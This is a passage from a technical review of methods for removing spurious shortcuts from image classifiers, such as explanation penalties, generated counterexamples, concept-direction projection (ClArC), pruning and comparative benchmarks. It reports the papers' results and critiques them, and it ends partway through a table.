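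Rieger and colleagues replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, which splits the model's output into a part β that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a remainder. Their loss is

L = −Σ_i Σ_c y_ic · log f(x_i)_c + λ · Σ_i Σ_S |β(x_i,S) − t_i,S|

where S is the group of pixels in picture i and t is the contribution it ought to make. For the coloured patches on skin images, t is 0. This penalty needs less memory than one on gradients, and developers can apply it while retraining only a network's last layers.

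The researchers located the patches automatically by looking for areas whose colour differed strongly from light skin. They then retrained the last layers of a VGG16 network and averaged the results over three runs.

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Pictures with patches deleted | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
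| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The new penalty did best, but only slightly better than deleting the affected images. The gradient penalty may be better than its results suggest, because limited memory forced the researchers to train it with different settings and kept them from searching more widely for good ones. More importantly, neither test set included cancers with patches, since the archive has none, so the experiment doesn't show whether a patch could still make the classifier miss a cancer. Nauta and colleagues tested this by pasting patches onto malignant lesions.

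Later results also suggest that these penalties work better on artificial marks than on real ones. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports that the gradient penalty raised accuracy on digits with misleading squares from 78.9% to 98.8%. On skin images without patches, an ordinary network scored 88.4%, while networks trained with the two penalties scored 88.1% and 87.9%.

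An artifact without a fixed location is harder to mask. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test set, which reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.2%. They then penalised the contributions of single pixels, because one pixel can show colour but not shape. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, which is still poor but better than the 10% expected from guessing.

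### Changing the map without changing the model

Anders and colleagues object that a penalty on the map doesn't guarantee a change in the model's behaviour. Suppose one pixel has a value of 0.9 in pictures with a tag and 0.1 in pictures without it. A model could add 5 points to the "horse" score as the pixel's value rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and nothing for changes outside that range. The gradient for that pixel would then be zero in every training picture, so the penalty would be zero too, but adding the tag would still raise the score by 5 points.

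Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that, under a mild assumption about the data, for any classifier there is another with the same outputs on the data but almost arbitrary explanation maps. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) makes the related point that penalties meant to keep maps stable when a picture is rotated or shifted can make the maps consistent while the model remains sensitive to the change.

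The proof shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training with a penalty will produce them. In the grey-square experiment, test accuracy recovered, so the penalty must have changed the network's decisions as well as its maps. But a developer can't take a darker patch on the map as evidence of success, because the training directly optimised for it. Testing the network with the artifact inserted and removed is more informative.

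### Training on generated counterexamples

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, create the missing pictures with a generative model. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, doesn't require anyone to know the artifact in advance. It repeats four steps:

1. For each training picture, software makes small, realistic changes until the classifier switches to another class.
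2. A teacher compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it has, the new picture gets the new label. If not, it keeps the original one.
4. The classifier trains again with the new pictures included.

For example, suppose that a classifier of smiling faces relies on a copyright tag. The software may turn "serious" into "smiling" just by changing the tag. The teacher sees that the mouth is the same, so the picture keeps the label "serious" and becomes a counterexample to the shortcut. (The paper's text adds both kinds of picture to the training data, while its formal listing of the algorithm adds only those that keep their label.)

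Validation accuracy doesn't reliably show when to stop, for the same reason as with penalties. Bender and colleagues instead measure the share of altered validation pictures in which the teacher agrees that the class has really changed. A high share suggests that the classifier now responds to the right feature.

The measure of success was average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four combinations of class and misleading feature. A model that predicted the class from the tag alone would get two combinations right and the other two wrong, for a score of 50%. The first four tasks in the table used 1,000 training pictures and a strong artificial link between the feature and the class.

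| Task | Misleading feature | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex of the person | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue slides | Hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles in rats | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 83.9% |

Some of the gain on the tag task may come from having more varied pictures, since random changes by a generative model, without a teacher, raised accuracy to 63.1%. The method also worked on the squares and smiling faces when the misleading feature perfectly predicted the class in the training data. Deletion can't help in that case, because it would remove an entire class.

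Most of these results depend on a second network acting as the teacher, trained on data without the artificial link. A developer who had such data could train the classifier on it directly. The researchers tested a human teacher only on the squares, with a weaker link, and the person's feedback improved the classifier. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance, so the method needs accurate feedback. People can easily judge whether a face is smiling, but judging whether an altered tissue slide still shows cancer would take a pathologist's time.

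The method also depends on the software that alters the images. When three older programs replaced the researchers' own, accuracy on the tissue slides stayed at 55.3% or fell below 51%. The gains were also smaller for classifiers built on UNI, a large pretrained pathology encoder. When only a final layer was trained on UNI's output, the method raised accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2%.

### Subtracting a watermark from the training pictures

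Schnake and colleagues look for a cleaner way to remove a mark than painting over it. Their method, DictXAI, describes each picture as a sum of elements from a dictionary, such as short strokes at different positions. For a picture x and dictionary elements d_j, it chooses the weights α_j that minimise

½ · ‖x − Σ_j α_j · d_j‖² + λ · Σ_j |α_j|

The first term penalises differences between the picture and the sum, and the second keeps most weights at zero. Anything the elements don't capture stays in the picture. Subtracting an element removes a stroke of the watermark and leaves any digit strokes beneath it largely intact.

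In one experiment, every handwritten six in the training data had a watermark: a horizontal stripe, a dotted line in varying positions, or a small signature in the corner. Software learned 400 dictionary elements from these contaminated pictures and ranked them by how much of their relevance fell on the watermark. The researchers removed the highest-ranked elements from the pictures and retrained the networks. They then tested the networks on digits where the watermark was equally common in every class.

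For the stripe, the best result was within 0.7 percentage points of a network retrained on clean pictures and required removing 2.8% of the elements. For the dotted line, it was within 0.0 points with 5.8% removed, and for the signature, within 0.2 points with 1.0% removed. The cleaned sixes looked almost like ordinary ones.

These figures were obtained under favourable conditions. A mask gave the exact location of the watermark. The researchers report the removal rate that gave the highest test accuracy, but a developer without balanced test pictures couldn't identify that rate. Handwritten digits are also far easier than photographs to build from a few strokes.

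The paper argues that cleaning the data "permanently prevents" the shortcut from returning in models trained later. This claim is too strong, partly because it is unclear whether the experiment involved training any new models. The main text describes training from scratch, but the supplement describes ten epochs of fine-tuning on a cleaned test set. If the final test used the same digits as the fine-tuning, all the accuracies would be somewhat too high.

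The cleaned pictures also retain a faint trace of the watermark. Since only the sixes were cleaned, a more sensitive network could learn that trace, much as encoders learn the traces of JPEG compression. Applying the same subtraction to every class would make the trace less informative. If only some pictures of a class had the mark, a developer could also train a small classifier to distinguish cleaned pictures from ones that never had the mark, using only the area where it was. Accuracy well above chance would suggest that the cleaning had left a trace, although pictures from a single source may differ there for other reasons.

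## Removing an artifact inside a trained network

Some features are hard to edit in pictures. In ImageNet, for example, some pictures of stoles show the shawl on a shop mannequin. The mannequin's head appears in different places and at different angles, so a developer can't cut out one head and paste it convincingly onto every other picture. The developer can instead look for the feature in the numbers the network computes from each picture and suppress it there. The head is a context cue rather than an artifact, because it was in front of the camera, but the repair is the same.

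### Fitting a direction

Each layer of a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, its activations, which can serve as the coordinates of a point. To fit a CAV, a developer collects pictures with and without the artifact, ideally all from one class, and runs them through the network up to a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of points. Anders and colleagues used a support vector machine, which in its standard form minimises

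½ · ‖v‖² + η · Σ max[0, 1 − t · (v · a + β)]

Here, a is a picture's list of activations, and t is 1 if the picture has the artifact and −1 if not. The constant η sets the penalty for points on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The weights v, rescaled to length 1, are the CAV.

A CAV captures whatever separates the two groups of images, which may be more than the artifact. For example, all the stole pictures with rounded corners show the same person in the same blue stole. When Anders and colleagues suppressed the resulting direction at an early layer, the corners lost relevance, but when they did so at a later layer, mainly the stole lost relevance.

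### Projecting the artifact out

Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) adds a step after the chosen layer and leaves the network's weights alone. The step moves every picture to the same position along v, namely the average position of clean pictures. If x is the layer's output and z is the mean output for clean pictures, then x exceeds the average along v by v · (x − z). Subtracting this excess gives

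h(x) = x − v · [v · (x − z)] = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

where I is the identity matrix. Everything perpendicular to v stays the same. (The paper later restates the formula with a minus sign before the last term. This is a slip, because h(z) would then no longer equal z.)

For example, suppose a layer outputs two numbers, a for the artifact and o for the object, and the network accepts a picture if 3a + 2o − 2 is positive. The average output for clean pictures is z = (0.1, 0.5). The table shows the scores before and after projection, first with the correct direction and then with a tilted one.

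| Picture | (a, o) | Original score | v = (1, 0) | v = (0.8, 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object, no mark | (0.1, 1.2) | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.81 |
| Object with mark | (1, 1.2) | 3.4 | 0.7 | −0.70 |
| Mark, no object | (1, 0) | 1.0 | −1.7 | −0.51 |
| Neither | (0.1, 0) | −1.7 | −1.7 | −0.62 |

With the correct direction, the network rejects the marked picture that has no object and still accepts both pictures of the object. With the tilted direction, it rejects every picture. The projection has effectively changed the weights on the mark and the object from 3 and 2 to 0.12 and −0.16, so the object now counts slightly against acceptance. A developer who checked only whether the network had stopped accepting marked pictures without the object would think the repair had worked.

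P-ClArC therefore assumes that the network represents every other feature in directions perpendicular to v. A real layer has hundreds of dimensions, and part of an error in v may lie along directions that hardly affect the class, so the damage could be smaller than in this example.

### Adding the direction during fine-tuning

The augmentative version, A-ClArC, can also modify activations instead of pixels. It uses the same formula, but z is the mean for pictures with the artifact, so the step adds the artifact. Anders and colleagues applied it at half strength to a random half of the training examples, so that the later layers learned to ignore the direction. They kept the earlier layers fixed because training them further would have changed what v represents.

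They fine-tuned VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet classes for each of four features: the jigsaw pattern, the border around mountain bikes, the mannequin head and a coloured pattern on ocarinas (small wind instruments). To test each network, they added the same direction v to the activations of every validation picture. The repaired networks did far better than comparison networks for all four features, and lost no accuracy on ordinary pictures.

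This test shows that a network ignores v, but not that v represents the artifact. The relevance maps partly check whether it does. Relevance fell on the jigsaw pattern, the border and the mannequin head, but on only part of the ocarina pattern, even though that network also passed the accuracy test. The researchers suggest that the pattern varied too much between pictures or that their examples did not define it well enough.

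The best layer depended on the feature. A-ClArC worked best at the input for the jigsaw pattern and at layer 10, the latest of the three layers tested, for the mannequin head. P-ClArC worked better at layer 4 for the laptop lid, and at layer 10 for mannequin heads and the bare upper bodies in pictures of swimming trunks. As with SpRAy, earlier layers suited simple features and later layers suited more variable ones. This is a rule of thumb, because only three layers were tested and complexity was judged by eye.

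### P-ClArC on three datasets

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on ImageNet, the ISIC 2019 skin images and Adience, a set of face photographs. The Adience network classified faces as male or female and used shirt collars as a sign of "male". The table shows average outputs for unedited pictures, after v was added to their activations, and after P-ClArC then removed it. The ImageNet figures are scores divided by each picture's largest score, and the others are probabilities.

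| Feature and layer | Class | Unedited | v added | v added, then P-ClArC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mannequin head, layer 4 | Correct class | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| | "Stole" | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Coloured patch, layer 10 | Correct class | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| | Benign mole | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Shirt collar, layer 10 | "Female" | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| | "Male" | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

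P-ClArC fixes each picture's position along v, so it cancels any shift along v by construction, which makes the recovery less impressive than it looks. The effect on unedited pictures is more informative. On ImageNet, their average scores changed by at most 0.03. For the skin images, the relevance maps at layer 10 showed a shift from the patches to the moles, but at layer 4 the moles often lost relevance too. Like Rieger and colleagues, the researchers did not test the network on cancers with patches.

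The collar direction came only from pictures of men and transferred badly to pictures of women, where it responded to long hair and a pearl necklace. P-ClArC corrected 8.4% of the network's errors on men and turned 0.4% of its correct answers into errors; for women, the figures were 3.1% and 0.9%. Since the network had been right 94% of the time, it lost more correct answers than it gained.

A test on coloured digits avoids the circularity, because the researchers added the colour to the images instead of shifting activations. The corrected network did better than the original on coloured digits, while projecting out a random direction made performance considerably worse. Even a successful projection only suppresses the artifact, without training the network to use something better in its place.

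### A better estimate of the direction

The weights of a linear classifier are often a poor estimate of the artifact's direction, for the same reason that relevance maps can highlight suppressors. Suppose that a mark adds 1 to the first of two activations, and that unrelated noise adds the same random amount to both. A classifier detects the mark best by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1), although the mark's direction is (1, 0). Projecting out the classifier's direction would leave half of the mark's effect in the first activation and move the other half to the second.

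Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a pattern-based CAV, which measures how each activation varies with the presence of the artifact:

v ∝ Σ (a − ā) · (t − t̄)

where ā and t̄ are averages over all the pictures. With two groups, this direction simply points from the mean of the clean pictures to the mean of the marked ones. In the example it is (1, 0), as long as the noise is equally common in both groups.

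Researchers can check a concept activation vector (CAV) by adding the artifact to a picture and comparing the CAV with the change this causes in the activations. The cosine similarity is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in ResNet18 for a green box in artificial bird pictures and for light reflections in skin images.

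| Pictures used to fit the CAV | Green box: pattern | Green box: classifier | Reflection: pattern | Reflection: classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same pictures with and without the artifact | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary pictures from the dataset | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The pattern-based CAV is clearly better, but its alignment with ordinary pictures is only about 0.5, lower than the 0.8 of the tilted direction that ruined the two-number example. These figures are averages over individual pictures, which vary. Alignment with the average change is usually higher. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) found that it was above 0.9 for pattern-based CAVs in VGG-16 and below 0.6 for those from classifiers.

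Classifier weights remain the better choice for detecting whether a picture contains the artifact, since that is what the classifier learned to do.

### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

A-ClArC and P-ClArC affect every class, including those for which the feature is valid evidence. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues introduced in the same 2023 paper, can correct a single class. It fine-tunes the later layers with an added penalty on the slope of the class score f along v:

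L = (∇f(a) · v)²

In the two-number example, the slope along (1, 0) is 3, so the penalty is 9. Training can reduce the artifact's weight and increase the object's to compensate, which P-ClArC cannot do. The penalty lengthened training of VGG-16 by about 20%, compared with 73% for the pixel-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. The penalty requires only a label for whether each picture has the artifact, not masks.

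To test correcting a single class, the researchers added timestamps to ImageNet pictures of tench, a kind of fish. A-ClArC and P-ClArC significantly reduced accuracy on classes that depend on similar features, such as "digital clock". RR-ClArC did not significantly reduce it when the penalty applied only to "tench".

The method also worked on artifacts that cover the whole picture. The researchers brightened hand X-rays from one age group, and VGG-16 learned to use the brightness. When they brightened all the test images, its accuracy was 49.8% before the repair and 77.7% after, with no change on normal images. For a faint digital message hidden in the pixel values of skin images, accuracy rose from 34.9% to 57.0%, well below the repaired network's 74.3% on clean images.

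The results of RR-ClArC also depend on the choice of CAV. Pahde and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-18 that had learned to associate timestamps with melanoma. Accuracy on timestamped images rose from 54% to 73% with a pattern-based CAV and to 59% with a CAV from a support vector machine. But accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76% with the pattern-based CAV and to 82% with the other, so the pattern-based CAV also removed more of the information the network used to classify clean images correctly.

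As with pixel-gradient penalties, a low slope doesn't guarantee that the network ignores the artifact, so the tests with inserted artifacts are better evidence.

### Correcting only the affected pictures

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) calls the harm that such edits do to clean pictures "collateral damage". To find its cause, Bareeva and colleagues measured how strongly clean pictures activate an artifact's direction. P-ClArC assumes that all clean pictures activate it equally, but skin images with pale or white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis, strongly activated the direction for reflections.

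Their remedy, reactive correction, applies P-ClArC only when a condition holds. The condition can be that the network predicts a class linked to the artifact, that a separate detector finds the artifact, or both. If several artifacts are present, the method removes all their directions together. With the directions as the columns of a matrix V, the step becomes

h(x) = x − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(x − z)

The table shows accuracy on ISIC 2019 for networks corrected for coloured patches, skin markings and reflections. The reactive version required both conditions.

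| Network | Test pictures | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Reactive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | Clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG16 | Clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |
| ResNet18 | Reflection on every picture | 50.1% | 45.1% | 50.3% |
| VGG16 | Reflection on every picture | 20.1% | 56.8% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Reflection on every picture | 57.9% | 51.7% | 63.0% |

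Reactive correction almost eliminated the damage to clean pictures but was much less effective at correcting the shortcut. For VGG16, it recovered only 7 points on pictures with reflections, compared with 37 for ordinary P-ClArC. The detector probably limited the recovery, because conditioning only on the predicted class gave 47.7%.

Even a perfect detector would not prevent every error. In the two-number example, it would correctly allow the correction on the marked picture of the object, but the tilted direction would still make the network reject that picture. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) addresses this by adjusting the CAVs of different features until they are perpendicular to one another. In a test on celebrity photographs with artificial artifacts, P-ClArC with an adjusted CAV performed well on images with and without the artifact. The adjustment can only protect features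 for which someone has fitted a CAV.

### Editing the weights of one layer

All these methods require the developer to choose a layer. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice, using a marked picture and a cleaned copy of it. Integrated Gradients, with the marked picture as the reference, divides the change in the network's output among the activations of each layer. The shares add up to the same total in every layer, so the layers can be compared. The software then estimates how much of the change an edit at each layer could influence and picks the layer with the highest estimate.

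The edit itself changes the layer's weights W. If the marked picture gives the layer an input k, the new weights are

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The software chooses the vector Λ so that k produces nearly the same output as the cleaned copy. The matrix C summarises the layer's usual inputs. For any other input q, the output changes by Λ · (kᵀC⁻¹q), which is close to zero if q has little in common with k.

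Yang and colleagues report that one cleaned picture can be enough for the edit. Cleaning one picture is far less work than cleaning a training set, although a poorly cleaned picture could teach the layer the wrong output. They argue theoretically that the edit preserves the network's other behaviour, but they assume that the network trained on both marked and clean versions of its pictures. Experimenters can easily create both versions, but a photographer's tagged picture usually exists in only one.

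### Pruning what trusted pictures do not use

Pruning means weakening or deleting parts of a network. In the SemanticLens study, Dreyer and colleagues deleted the 40 neurons labelled as responding to rulers, plasters or red skin, out of 512 in a late layer of their melanoma classifier. The network remained highly sensitive to all three. Adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20%, so other neurons evidently carried the same information.

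Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider a developer who doesn't know of any artifact. The developer has downloaded a network and has a small set of trusted pictures, on which its predictions and relevance maps look fine. Bykov and colleagues needed artificial watermarks to decide which features to drop, but this method needs only the trusted pictures. It multiplies each unit's activation a by

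c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

where E[a²] is the average of a² over the trusted pictures and λ sets the strength. If λ is 0.1, a unit for horses' heads with an average of 0.9 keeps 90% of its activation. A unit for copyright tags, with an average of 0.001 because no trusted picture has a tag, keeps about 1%.

A single unit may respond to both heads and tags, so a second version applies principal component analysis to the activations for the trusted pictures and shrinks the directions that contribute little to those activations.

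The researchers used 700 trusted pictures per class and chose the strongest pruning that reduced accuracy on clean pictures by no more than 5%. On ISIC 2019, the second version was the only method they tried that raised accuracy on pictures with coloured patches by more than 10 points. Retraining the whole network on the trusted pictures left that accuracy almost unchanged, because training on those pictures did not penalize the use of patches. Pruning also made networks less sensitive to the carton watermark, which, together with a web address, marks about 44% of the carton training pictures.

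No method helped with the grey frame, which surrounds only 2.8% of the mountain bike training pictures. The frame had little effect to begin with, so the loss of useful features may have outweighed the gain. A small trusted set makes such losses more likely, because it may not show every useful feature. Accuracy on clean images usually fell when the set had fewer pictures.

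## How well the repairs work when compared

Repairing a shortcut may lower the reported accuracy. Suppose a tag matches the class in 98% of a dataset's pictures, including the test pictures. A network that uses only the tag scores 98%. If a repaired network ignores the tag and recognises 90% of the objects, it scores 90%.

The drop can be much larger when the objects are hard to recognise. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Ali Alavi trained a network to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four added marks: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. The network scored 99.2% on test pictures marked the same way, although accuracy based on the animals alone could reach only about 73%. When all four marks pointed to the wrong animal, it got every picture wrong.

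### What to measure instead

One alternative is to measure accuracy with the mark on every test picture, which should be close to clean accuracy after a successful repair. But this accuracy also falls when the mark hides part of the object, and it can conflict with results for the affected class. For example, Li and colleagues tested EIIL, a method that guesses which training pictures share a shortcut. It reduced ResNet-50's carton gap from 30 to 24 points, but the drop in overall accuracy caused by the watermark grew from 25.4 to 33.5 points.

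Other tests score each group, meaning each combination of class and artifact, separately. Researchers report average group accuracy and the lowest group score, called worst-group accuracy, which is 0% for a network that looks only at the tag. These measures are unreliable when a group is tiny, because a group of two pictures can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. Li and colleagues add that with several shortcuts, worst-group accuracy mainly reflects the pictures in which all of them mislead, so it can miss a drop in accuracy on pictures in which only one does.

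If a repair penalised relevance on the mark, low relevance there afterwards is weak evidence that the repair worked. The same applies to the slope of the class score along a concept activation vector, which RR-ClArC trains the network to reduce. Suppose the artifact's true direction is (1, 0) and the object's is (0, 1), but the artifact's direction is estimated as (0.8, −0.6). A network with weights of 1.5 on the artifact and 2 on the object then has a slope of 1.5 · 0.8 − 2 · 0.6 = 0 along the estimated direction. It passes the test even though the artifact still affects its decisions.

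Even a good result on all these measures applies only to the artifact tested. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a network that avoids a known shortcut may have switched to an unknown one.

### Five repairs with very little data

The most direct comparison is the April 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender. They compared P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) with two general methods that use group labels:

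- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight in training to whichever groups the network currently does worst on.
- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a set with equally many pictures from each group.

The researchers used the five tasks on which Bender's group had tested CFKD. For four of them, they made two versions of the dataset, each with 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, the misleading feature matched the class in 98% of pictures, leaving two minority groups of eight training and two validation pictures each. In the asymmetric version, the feature was evenly split within one class, leaving only one minority group. The follicle dataset kept its original 1,507 pictures.

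All the repairs started from the same ResNet-18 networks, trained from scratch. The table shows average group accuracy when the methods that need group labels were given the true labels.

| Task and misleading feature | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares, background (symmetric) | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
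| Squares, background (asymmetric) | 68.1% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 85.2% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, watermark (symmetric) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Smiling, watermark (asymmetric) | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair, sex (symmetric) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Blond hair, sex (asymmetric) | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
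| Tissue, hospital (symmetric) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tissue, hospital (asymmetric) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
| Mean | 64.7% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 78.9% | 84.1% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets, but on the asymmetric tissue slides its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find out why, because they had no pathologist to judge the altered slides.

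The lack of data hurt DFR most. It usually had only 32 pictures to retrain on, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly because it had memorised them in its original training, so there were almost no errors to learn from. DFR came second on the follicles, where it had 372 pictures and the network started at 81.6% accuracy on them. Its inventors recommend retraining on pictures the network has not seen, but the study did not do this because it gave every method the same data.

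Reweighting can't make up for missing variety either. Eight pictures given 49 times the usual weight have the influence of 392, but they still show only eight faces or pieces of tissue.

The tiny validation groups also made it hard to choose settings. On the follicle images, the researchers picked a version of P-ClArC that scored 76.6% on the test set, but an otherwise identical version with a pattern-based CAV would have scored 81.1%. RR-ClArC was especially sensitive to its settings, and those that worked well on one dataset could fail on another.

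### When the group labels come from SpRAy

Developers rarely have group labels, so Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain them with SpRAy. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand on plots of the relevance maps, knowing which feature they were looking for. For the symmetric smiling task, only six of the 30 pictures that SpRAy put in one of the minority groups belonged there.

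On the tissue slides, SpRAy grouped some pictures by a black bar covering part of the image instead of by hospital. This counted as a failure in the study because the aim was to label hospitals. But the bar appeared only in pictures of healthy tissue, so SpRAy had found another possible artifact, one nobody had planned.

With these labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on the symmetric smiling task and from 79.8% to 68.8% on the follicles, which is worse than no repair. On the smiling task, another RR-ClArC network trained with the same labels did about as well as the best one trained with true labels, but the mislabelled validation pictures had led the researchers to choose a worse one.

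The study supports the artifact-specific methods when data are scarce, but the ranking is less certain than the table suggests. The study used only one starting network per dataset. CFKD again relied on a teacher network trained on balanced data, although the other methods had the comparable advantage of perfect group labels. Bender also helped to invent CFKD, and many of the figures appear in the 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues, so neither paper independently confirms the other. Where the two papers differ, the gaps are large, with DFR scoring 82.7% on the follicles in one and 73.3% in the other.

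### Several shortcuts at once

The reproducibility study had one intended shortcut per dataset, while Li and colleagues studied datasets with several. On ImageNet, they kept ResNet-50's features fixed and retrained its last layer on pictures with added watermarks, altered textures or replaced backgrounds. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the test pictures have a watermark, an altered texture or a background from a random class instead of the correct class.

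| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Watermark | Carton gap | Texture | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.4% | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| Watermark added | 76.3% | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Texture altered | 75.9% | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Background replaced | 76.0% | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| All three, one last layer | 76.0% | −6.7 | +18 | −66.8 | −5.1 |
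| All three, last-layer ensemble | 76.3% | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

Each single repair helped with its own shortcut but made at least one other measure slightly worse. The rise in the carton gap from 30 to 36 points corresponds to three pictures, and adding watermarks increased the background loss by only 0.15 points.

The last-layer ensemble is Li and colleagues' own remedy. It trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered picture and one on unaltered pictures. A further classifier estimates the probability P(d|x) that picture x has alteration d, and the final score for class y is a weighted sum:

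score(y) = Σ_d P(d|x) · score_d(y)

The weighting of the layers matters, since a plain average gave a watermark loss of 17.8 points and a carton gap of 36. But much of the benefit on watermarks came from using all three kinds of altered picture, because a single last layer trained on them also improved on ordinary training in every column except clean accuracy. The ensemble also worked on a vision transformer pretrained with MAE, where it cut the carton gap from 24 to 6 points and left clean accuracy at 83.7%.

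The side effects were much larger on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which the background and a second object both usually match the type of car. These are context shortcuts, but the repairs tested were the same. With ordinary training, accuracy dropped by about 15 points when only the background was misleading and by 11 when only the second object was. Group DRO with background labels reduced the background drop to 4 points but raised the object drop to 27. With object labels instead, the background drop rose to 31 points and the object drop nearly disappeared. Methods that infer the labels had the same problem, because the network learned the background first and the object later, so the inferred labels depended on when training paused.

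Later work confirms the effect but interprets it more narrowly. Alavi gives a theory of simple linear models, in which each feature adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the right class. Suppose the object is worth 1 point, and the background and a watermark are worth 2 each. If only the background misleads, the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the model is right. Once a repair removes the watermark's influence, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, and the model is wrong. It relies on the background as much as before but has lost the 2 points the watermark happened to add. If both mislead, the repair improves the total from −3 to −1, so the worst case never gets worse.

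Alavi tested this on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, some with a translucent watermark. Removing the watermark shortcut lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%. Repairing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Li and colleagues' UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since Group DRO with either set of labels reduced the loss of accuracy when both cues were misleading. "Amplified reliance" may therefore be the wrong description of many of these cases. The theory doesn't cover some cases, such as when altered textures make a watermark stand out more. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a repair for several shortcuts in transformers, says the effects of interactions between shortcuts are still unknown.

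### Labels, costs and clean accuracy

Alavi also compared exact edits, which replace only the misleading feature, with methods that use group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Training | Birds, background and watermark | Birds, background | UrbanCars | Blond hair, sex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 66.5% | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
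| Exact edits | 98.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | Not available |
| Edits by a generative model | 78.9% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |
| Group DRO | 85.6% | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| DFR | 89.6% | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |

DFR looks far better here than in the reproducibility study. These datasets are larger, and the pretrained network already had useful features. Alavi's own method also depends heavily on the features. Retraining only the last layer gave 95.7% on the birds with watermarks but 19.0% on the cats and dogs, where the network was trained from scratch and never learned to represent the animals well.

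The repairs also differ in what they require of a developer. The accuracy figures below come from different datasets, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Repair | Labels needed | Training cost | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding the mark to all classes | None beyond the classes | Ordinary retraining | 76.4% to 76.3% on ImageNet |
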